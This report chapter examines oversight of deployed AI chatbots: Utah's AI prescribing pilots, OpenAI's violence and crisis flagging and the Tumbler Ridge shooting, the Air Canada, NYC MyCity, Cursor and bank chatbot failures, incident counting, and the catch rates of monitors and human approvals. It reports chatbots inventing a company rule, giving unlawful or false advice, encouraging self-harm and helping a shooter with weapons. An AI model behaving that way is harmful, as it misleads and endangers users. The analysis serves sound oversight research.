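| Retrospective review of every prescription | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, in HealthDay's account |
| Later sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month, in HealthDay's account |
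| Average patients per medicine under prior review | 1.3 | 12.5 |

Nolla's first stage is shorter but provides more information about each medicine. The likely harm is also smaller. Chief executive Luis Wenus says the most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Under the cost rule for escalation, lower potential harm justifies less review at the same error rate. However, a patient with a first prescription may not know how she reacts to the medicine, unlike a patient renewing lisinopril.

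Nolla's pilot is also better set up to detect harm. The company met the Medical Licensing Board before approval, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins in which patients who aren't improving are moved to a clinician. If patients keep answering, these check-ins will give the state evidence about whether patients improve, as well as how often reviewers agree with the chatbot.

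Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. Before Doctronic's own launch, a company study of 500 urgent-care cases found that its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but the first physician in Utah agreed with only 91% of its renewals. This gap is a good reason not to treat a company's earlier results as a forecast for a new service, though it doesn't prove that performance fell, because the tasks were different.

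Federal law could still limit all of these pilots, because a state can't decide by agreement whether an app is a medical device that needs FDA review before use. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app raises that question.

Two more pilots had won approval by October but had not yet started. August AI plans to authorise routine refills for people with chronic conditions. Expect Fitness plans to design exercise and care programmes for women with pelvic-floor problems. Both need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. Doctronic's agreement defines its phases by number of patients and does not explicitly require this approval, although the state has since said that safety must come first.

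The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is also overseeing a 12-month pilot in mental health care with Legion Health, and Cybernews reports that other pilots will follow at two of the state's large health systems. According to the slides for the Medical Licensing Board, its members are being asked to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. If many go ahead, the Office will receive more monthly reports than its staff can read closely, the same problem any team of reviewers faces.

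## What chatbot providers report about crisis and violence monitoring

In Utah, a state office and each company agreed on how many prescriptions physicians would review. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides for itself when a conversation about violence or suicide should reach another person. Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI, journalists, and people suing the company.

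### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent content. Software first scans what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers, language models that reason about a case, blocklists, and hash-matching, which looks for files with the same hash as known harmful ones.

Trained staff then examine each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. This context can help them tell whether "I know where he parks" is a line from a short story or follows a week of angry messages about a colleague. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for closer review. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person opening new ones. Users can appeal.

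Staff investigate the most worrying cases in more depth, assessing the risk using "structured criteria" that the post doesn't list. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI therefore has different thresholds for banning a user and for referring them to the police. It can ban someone for breaking its rules on violence without telling anyone outside the company. After the ban, it can no longer monitor that person unless they return and it recognises them.

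OpenAI announced a milder response on 30 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A false alarm that interrupts a novelist's chat is much less serious than one that leads to a visit from the police.

Comparing OpenAI with other providers is difficult because the available figures concern different stages of handling dangerous requests. Anthropic and Google have published error rates for software that detects such requests, but those rates don't show how often staff contact the police. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%. The difference is troubling, but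 refusal rates don't show whether anybody notices who is making the requests.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble. The third column of the table below converts these percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million weekly users | Share of messages |
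|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.03% |

The same person can show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total.

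To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. The company admits that its detection produces false alarms because a system strict enough to avoid them would miss too many people.

False flags and missed cases can both change the estimate substantially. The true share of users at risk is the flagged share multiplied by the software's precision and divided by its sensitivity. If the software flags 0.15% of users, half the flags are right, and it finds 90% of the people at risk, the true share is about 0.08%. If 90% of the flags are right but it finds only half the people at risk, the true share is 0.27%. The post gives neither rate and doesn't explain whether OpenAI corrected for these errors.

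These estimates describe ChatGPT's users in autumn 2025. OpenAI called them initial and warned that they could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. A lower figure in a later year could mean that fewer users were in distress or that OpenAI had narrowed a definition.

The same post reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies and found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from a new version of the GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This agreement doesn't support the estimates, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users were in crisis.

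How good 71% agreement is depends on how often clinicians would agree by chance. If two clinicians each approved half of all replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI describes the agreement as only "fair".

### Escalation when a user is suicidal

The mildest response is a message with a crisis line number, for the user's country or region where possible. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a model it considers safer, so the user gets more careful replies, though still from a chatbot.

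Parents can link their OpenAI account to their teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect that the teenager may be in acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification, without showing them the conversation. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could receive notifications.

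In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A suicidal adult who ignores that advice may therefore not reach anyone who can help.

There is little evidence on whether these measures help. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't publish the starting rate, so the drop could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a set of difficult test conversations, 91% of the new version's replies met the standard, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, because the company chose cases its models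 were getting wrong.

All of these figures measure what ChatGPT writes, not whether a user rang the hotline, got an answer or felt safer the next day. OpenAI could count how many people tap the number, but a tap doesn't prove that they spoke to a counsellor. The tests with simulated users who declined help also showed that a good first reply doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will keep offering help.

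Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media examined the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that it often alerted parents late or not at all when minors discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Families that rely on these alerts could be worse off than those that never expected them, if the parents assume that no alert means all is well.

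### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Between 25 and 27 people were reportedly injured.

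OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's response in a letter to Canadian ministers dated 26 February. OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

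After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for recognising people who return after a ban had not detected her. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

The letter leaves out the disagreement among OpenAI's staff, which the *Wall Street Journal* revealed and The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. British Columbia's later lawsuit goes further and alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk, but no court has tested this.

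Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (November 2026) describes material from her chat history that its reporter reviewed. Between June 2025 and February 2026, it reports, she had repeated conversations about firearms, and others about explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. If those dates are right, most of this period came after the ban, and she presumably used the second account for the later conversations. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter whether any monitor flagged them.

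The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) concludes that detection worked and that the failure came afterwards. This is true of the first account, but OpenAI either didn't detect the conversations on the second or didn't connect them to someone it had already banned for violence. A different decision in June might have brought in the police, and better detection of returning users would have given OpenAI a chance to reconsider.

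### How the referral standard changed

In 2025, OpenAI's policy was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Futurism. By April 2026, the company's post said "we notify law enforcement". The threat still had to be "imminent", but the harm no longer had to be serious or physical.

The more important change is to the evidence reviewers need. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for a user who may pose an imminent risk without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The revision is sensible because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen.

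The letter says OpenAI brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which puts the start of that work before the shooting. It doesn't say when the new criteria took effect or whether staff applied them to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Reopening old violence cases that had narrowly missed the threshold would have been the equivalent of Osei's search for other affected customers.

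OpenAI also knew what happened later when it said that it would refer the account today. A fairer test would give reviewers the June 2025 conversations mixed with many similar ones from people who never hurt anybody, without telling them which was which. That would show whether the new criteria pick out this user or would refer nearly everyone in the sample to the police.

Evan Solomon, Canada's federal minister for AI, said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

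### Should companies call the police sooner?

The argument for a lower threshold is that, under the cost rule for escalation, even a small chance of several deaths can justify a referral if the referral itself does little damage.

The police may also know things the company doesn't. The shooter had a history of contact with the police over her mental health, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. An officer who received the ChatGPT conversations could have read them alongside the earlier police files, which OpenAI's reviewers could not see. This seems the best reason for referring uncertain cases to the police, because the company would only have to recognise that a conversation deserved a closer look.

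But real plots are so rare that a lower threshold would mostly add harmless people to the list. Some of them might not have written the messages. Futurism warns that "swatters" could pose as someone else and make violent threats so that armed officers turn up at that person's door. It also asks how OpenAI would know where to send emergency responders. According to British Columbia's complaint, the company held a name, an email address, IP addresses and an approximate location for both of the shooter's accounts. That is probably enough to choose a police force, but an approximate location may not identify the right house.

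Police contact can do serious harm when the suspicion is wrong. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a case in Brazil in which OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy.

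The man's lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to an innocent man being detained for nearly two months. The replies could help to establish which happened, for example by showing whether the man was using ChatGPT to write fiction, or whether ChatGPT had introduced the idea of violence. So a company that refers someone to the police should send the whole exchange.

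Many people are also uneasy about a private company judging who is dangerous. Its reviewers use internal criteria that the public hasn't seen and that the company can change at any time. A high threshold for reporting doesn't solve this problem, because OpenAI was also judging danger when it decided not to call the police about the June account. This is a reason to set a public standard, which would need to protect companies that make reasonable decisions in good faith. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits would push them to report almost everything.

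Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry, which Britain set up after the 2024 murders of three girls, that it would be impractical to tell the police about all the hate speech the site removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). His warning would apply to a company that forwarded every automated flag, but OpenAI refers cases only after people have investigated them.

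Hindsight makes it harder to judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police. British Columbia's lawsuit claims that one call "could have prevented the tragedy", but as The Next Web acknowledges, nobody can know whether the police would have acted or whether the law would have let them intervene. It would help to know how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt no one, and how often the same employees had recommended a referral, but only OpenAI could supply those figures. Still, some staff wanted to call the police in June 2025, before they knew what would happen, so their concern can't be attributed to hindsight.

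### The Canadian lawsuits

When Altman apologised in April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits are therefore asking courts to decide whether OpenAI had a duty that no statute states.

A victim's family sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that families began filing wrongful death, negligence and product liability claims in a US federal court in April. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims after 30 more people joined.

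On 21 September, the government of British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. The suit accuses them of negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

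OpenAI will probably cite privacy in its defence, since it has already given privacy as a reason for its decision. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 for users outside the EU and the US allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. This weakens any claim that privacy prevented OpenAI from contacting them, but the policy didn't promise disclosure, so it doesn't establish a duty to disclose.

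The province also wants the shooter's conversations with the chatbot. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company shared them with the police but declined to give them to the provincial government. Without them, a court can't judge whether the reviewers in June 2025 saw an obvious threat or an ambiguous one.

### More than 200 referrals

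OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that they are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo observes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the revised criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI also didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest.

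OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence of success, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The farmer disputes his case, and the two stories don't show what happened in the roughly 200 others.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data between January and June 2026. Governments sent those requests to OpenAI, whereas a referral is information that OpenAI volunteers, so comparing 28 with 200 would not show whether policy had changed.

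Even a complete series of referral counts would be as hard to interpret as the crisis-referral counts that California requires, and it would also leave out the cases that monitoring missed. OpenAI learned of the second Tumbler Ridge account only because the police published a name. If no monitor flags an attacker's account and no investigator asks about it, the case won't appear in any of the company's statistics.

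Even OpenAI has difficulty tracking the outcomes of its referrals to police. It can record that it contacted them, but it may never learn whether officers visited, found a weapon or upset a family for no reason. Its records can therefore look the same whether a referral prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are supposed to show how well the safeguards work, with supporting data, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to any particular measures. The most useful measures would be the numbers of flags, human reviews, bans and referrals in each country, and the share of referrals that the police considered credible.

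OpenAI would still choose and count the cases itself. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the counts and reread a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed. To look for cases the monitors missed, the auditor would also need a sample, weighted by risk, of conversations that no monitor had flagged.

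## Case reports and complaints

A company's own figures leave out the failures it never noticed. Some of these become public because a customer sues, a journalist tests the chatbot, or a user posts its reply online. Such cases can show in detail how a failure happened, but not how common it is, because people rarely report conversations that went well.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after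 travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, describes what followed. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for CA$794.98 and CA$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

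Air Canada argued to the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The much-quoted phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's interpretation of this argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

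The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other.

This finding gives other deployers little guidance on monitoring. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used. The decision doesn't discuss whether anyone had tested it or read a sample of its answers, so we don't know how much checking the tribunal would have considered enough. Mondaq adds that a Canadian small-claims decision doesn't bind US courts, although the tribunal relied almost entirely on existing law.

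The most obvious missing check was comparing the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to. A reviewer, or a monitor given both texts, could have spotted the contradiction in a minute. It's less clear that this would have helped Moffatt, because Air Canada didn't pay even after an employee had admitted the error.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. It seems to have added the two fares up to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, which left Moffatt $10 short.

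Moffatt's screenshot was crucial, since the decision mentions no log or transcript from Air Canada. The award came 15 months after the first application, and many customers would have given up before then. The decision doesn't mention any search for other passengers who received the same answer.

### New York's business chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot had said employers could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate based on a tenant's source of income. The chatbot also told reporters that shops could refuse cash, which a city law has forbidden since 2020.

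The reporters found these errors by asking questions they already knew the answers to. City staff could have done the same before the launch. That month, the city's commissioner for small business services had told a panel that a mistake like Air Canada's "can't happen to government".

Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix New York City's chatbot but left it online. The city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

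The Markup doesn't name any business that followed the unlawful advice, so the case shows what the chatbot told people, but not that any waiter lost tips because of it. Anyone harmed this way would be hard to find, because a waiter whose employer kept the tips would probably not know where the employer got the idea.

The city monitored the chatbot, but the city's figures were unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined records from July and August 2025, when users asked more than 2,200 questions. Only 70 respondents rated an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of the ratings were negative. The auditors concluded that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The city preferred to measure negative ratings as a share of all responses, which was about 2.25%.

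Neither percentage is an error rate. People who rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, while the city counted everyone who didn't respond as satisfied. Checking a random sample of 200 answers against the city's rules would have been more informative.

The city also claimed that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors found that the city had based this figure on the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked. Using the number of questions, they calculated a rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. At 84.8%, 2,200 questions would produce about 330 inaccurate or missing answers, compared with 110 at 95%.

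The city's August report recorded no inconsistent answers. Yet when the auditors asked twice about a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed reply. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or who speak English as a second language.

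From March 2025, the chatbot also covered general city services, including benefits. It sometimes answered questions about cash assistance by saying it only had information on New York City government topics, although cash assistance is one of them. The city analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23 about government services and programmes, including five about childcare.

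The chatbot couldn't refuse anyone a benefit. City officials cited a state rule that leaves eligibility decisions to social services. But a parent who gets no answer about childcare may not apply. The audit doesn't establish that anyone lost a benefit this way. To find out, the city would have to link unanswered questions to later applications, and so identify people who may have asked anonymously.

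The auditors recommended structured tests to find inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The city replied that it already ran such tests, but supplied only a one-page summary of one from 2023.

New York City closed the chatbot to save money. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the earlier reporting and suggested the cut. By 4 February, the city had replaced the chatbot with a notice that the "beta test has ended", which did not help any restaurant owner still following a wrong answer from 2024. The city has since proposed penalties for businesses whose automated service repeatedly gives wrong answers.

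### A rule that didn't exist

In April 2025, Cursor, a program that helps people write software, began logging some users out when they switched devices. One of them contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam", a chatbot, citing a rule the company did not have. According to eWeek, the email said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

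*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the user posted about the exchange on Hacker News and Reddit, and that other users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a post in which co-founder Michael Truell apologised for "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He blamed the logouts on a change to improve security. The company began labelling support emails written by AI. Fanatical Futurist's blog post *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025) says that Truell reported refunding the user.

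The logouts were caused by a real fault, but customers who believe the invented rule will think they are deliberate and have no reason to report a bug. The company may therefore take longer to discover it.

This error also called for a different check from the Air Canada error. A monitor could have compared the airline's answer with its correct page. Sam's rule didn't come from any policy, so a monitor that only looked for contradictions might have missed it. Airbnb's test of whether the sources support an answer would have suited this case better. Labelling the email as machine-written doesn't help customers work out whether the rule is real.

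Reading a sample of Sam's emails might not have caught the error either. The *New York Times*, quoted in the AI Incident Database, reported that the chatbot had given the false rule to several customers. If there were five of them and staff read a random 1% of all replies, the chance of seeing at least one of the five would be about 5%. Noticing a problem doesn't always prevent harm either. OpenAI noticed a worrying conversation before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the shooting still happened. A case in which a check was missing therefore doesn't prove that the check would have prevented the harm.

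### Bank customers with nowhere to go

The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots quotes complaints that customers made between 2020 and 2023. All ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and the report cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per customer interaction. The bureau suggests that replacing staff may also protect revenue, because automated systems may be less likely to waive fees.

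One person received a notice from a debt collector for a debt they said they didn't owe. The company's phone system prompted them for account details, and its online chat repeatedly directed them to log in, which they couldn't do because they had no account. Each reply might have looked harmless to a monitor, since logging in is reasonable advice for an account holder. A simple rule that alerts staff when a chatbot repeats the same instruction three times would have had a better chance of catching the problem.

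In another complaint, a customer couldn't refinance a home because the mortgage company couldn't open their credit report. The chatbot confirmed that the report was "unlocked" and "unfrozen", which was what the customer was questioning. The CFPB points out that a chatbot can't resolve a dispute about a record by repeating it. The customer and the mortgage company then spent two weeks trying to reach a person.

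In the report's main example of a missed dispute, a customer used a chat service to dispute a transaction and was promised a provisional refund within 48 hours. The following week there was no refund and no record of a dispute. A second "chat agent" confirmed that the first had never opened one, made the same promise and couldn't provide a case number. After another 48 hours, the account still showed no dispute. The agents may have been human, as the bureau mentions "highly scripted representatives" alongside chatbots. In either case, comparing promised disputes with opened ones each day would have revealed the problem.

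Such a failure can also cause customers to lose a legal right. Mondaq gives the example of Regulation Z, a US rule on consumer credit. A formal notice of a billing error must generally be in writing and reach the address the lender has chosen for them within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. A message to the lender's chatbot may not count. If the chatbot replies that it has opened a dispute, the customer has little reason to send a letter, and the 60 days may run out. The monitor should therefore look for messages such as "I dispute this charge" and check that the reply explains where to send the notice.

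These complaints give only the customers' side, and the bureau selected them to illustrate problems. The report also states that it doesn't interpret any law.

In a blog post on the same subject, "The CFPB has entered the chat", the CFPB promised to use "all the available tools" to prevent harm to consumers. The post is now marked as archived, with a warning that it may be outdated. The laws it refers to don't depend on it, but the post is no longer good evidence of how closely the bureau watches banks' chatbots.

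### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, but counting their entries can be badly misleading. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows this using two databases. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports sent in by contributors, held 1,460 incidents at the time. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news articles and held 9,218.

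The researchers looked for cases in which US users sought support from a chatbot and it encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They then separated individual cases from duplicates, safety tests and "composite" entries, which describe a general pattern instead of a particular event.

| Database | Year | Matching entries | Individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | 2024 | 8 | 1 |
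| OECD monitor | 2025 | 77 | 3 |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 12 | 6 |

These counts were meant to provide a lower bound on the true total. The raw entries in the OECD monitor would have put that bound at 77 for 2025, but only three cases were left after the researchers removed composites and duplicates. The apparent rise since 2024 shrank from nearly tenfold to threefold, and a change from one case to three is too small to establish a trend.

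The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but the researchers' software estimated that the database's 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two composite entries. One of the two was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which counts users in distress, not harmful replies.

Duplicates arise partly because the OECD monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day period, so later coverage of the same event can become a new incident. For example, the *New York Times* wrote about Cursor's chatbot a month after the event. The AI Incident Database keeps that article in the same record as the earlier ones, but a four-day limit could have put it in a separate one.

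Databases also miss most harm. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's published percentages with estimates of chatbot use in the US to estimate that 2.4 million conversations contained harmful replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These figures are probably too high, because they rely on failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. They also apply OpenAI's rates to every other company's chatbots. But even if the true number for 2025 were a hundredth of the estimate, the three cases left in the OECD monitor would represent fewer than one in 10,000 of those conversations.

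The same estimates show why a rising count doesn't mean that chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew from about 4 million to 12 million. The number with a harmful reply also rose, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers gave this interpretation a probability of only 59%, and put the chance that the data can't settle the question at 32%.

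An incident reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then adds the report. The three failures by deployers described here were more likely than most to be reported, because Moffatt was unusually persistent, New York has many journalists, and Cursor's customers are programmers who use public forums.

Mandatory reporting does little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. The laws in California and New York State cover only the most serious incidents and a few of the most advanced AI developers.

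A wrong refund refusal is unlikely to appear in any of these sources. The coat's owner complained only to the shop, and most of the other customers Osei found in the log probably never knew the chatbot had misled them.

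## What monitoring costs users

If the shop had asked an employee to approve every refusal in advance, the coat's owner might have had the refund within a day. But customers who were correctly refused would have waited too, and the employee would have read whatever they had told the chatbot about their health or money. Monitoring can burden users with delays, needless refusals and transfers, repeated requests for confirmation, loss of privacy, and higher prices. Most measurements of these effects come from companies that run the chatbots.

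### Delay, needless refusals and money

An automated monitor may add very little delay. At Airbnb, the checks and formatting typically took less than a second. Waiting for a person takes far longer, although the waits of 20 to 95 minutes in the earlier queueing example were calculated, not measured.

Needless refusals seem rare in general chat. Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month. In Utah's prescription pilot, the reviewing physician judged that nearly 9% of requests had been escalated needlessly, though the sample was small. A chat user who is wrongly refused can often rephrase the question, while the Utah patients needed a telehealth appointment.

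In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, a monitor approves or blocks each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

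Automated checks are also cheap enough that Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for them in August 2026. Human review can cost more than a chatbot saves. The CFPB's report estimates that a chatbot saves a bank about $0.70 per interaction, so if each review costs $5, the savings are gone once staff review 14% of interactions. None of these sources examines whether customers then pay higher fees.

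### Confirmation requests that nobody reads

A chatbot that can take actions often asks the user to confirm them first, which makes the user the reviewer. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the actions are probably safe. Yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, so they evidently read some requests. (Rejecting a plan may simply mean that the user wants something different.)

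Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers stopped six. Asking a person as well would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

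Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the monitor the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment for the dangerous command, so people with long sessions may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue. Despite these limitations, 13.6% is a very poor result for a safeguard.

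By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a whole type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests disabled. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but the teams that adopted it may already have been faster.

Independent studies are much smaller but suggest the same thing. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the request hadn't made the consequences clear. These reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

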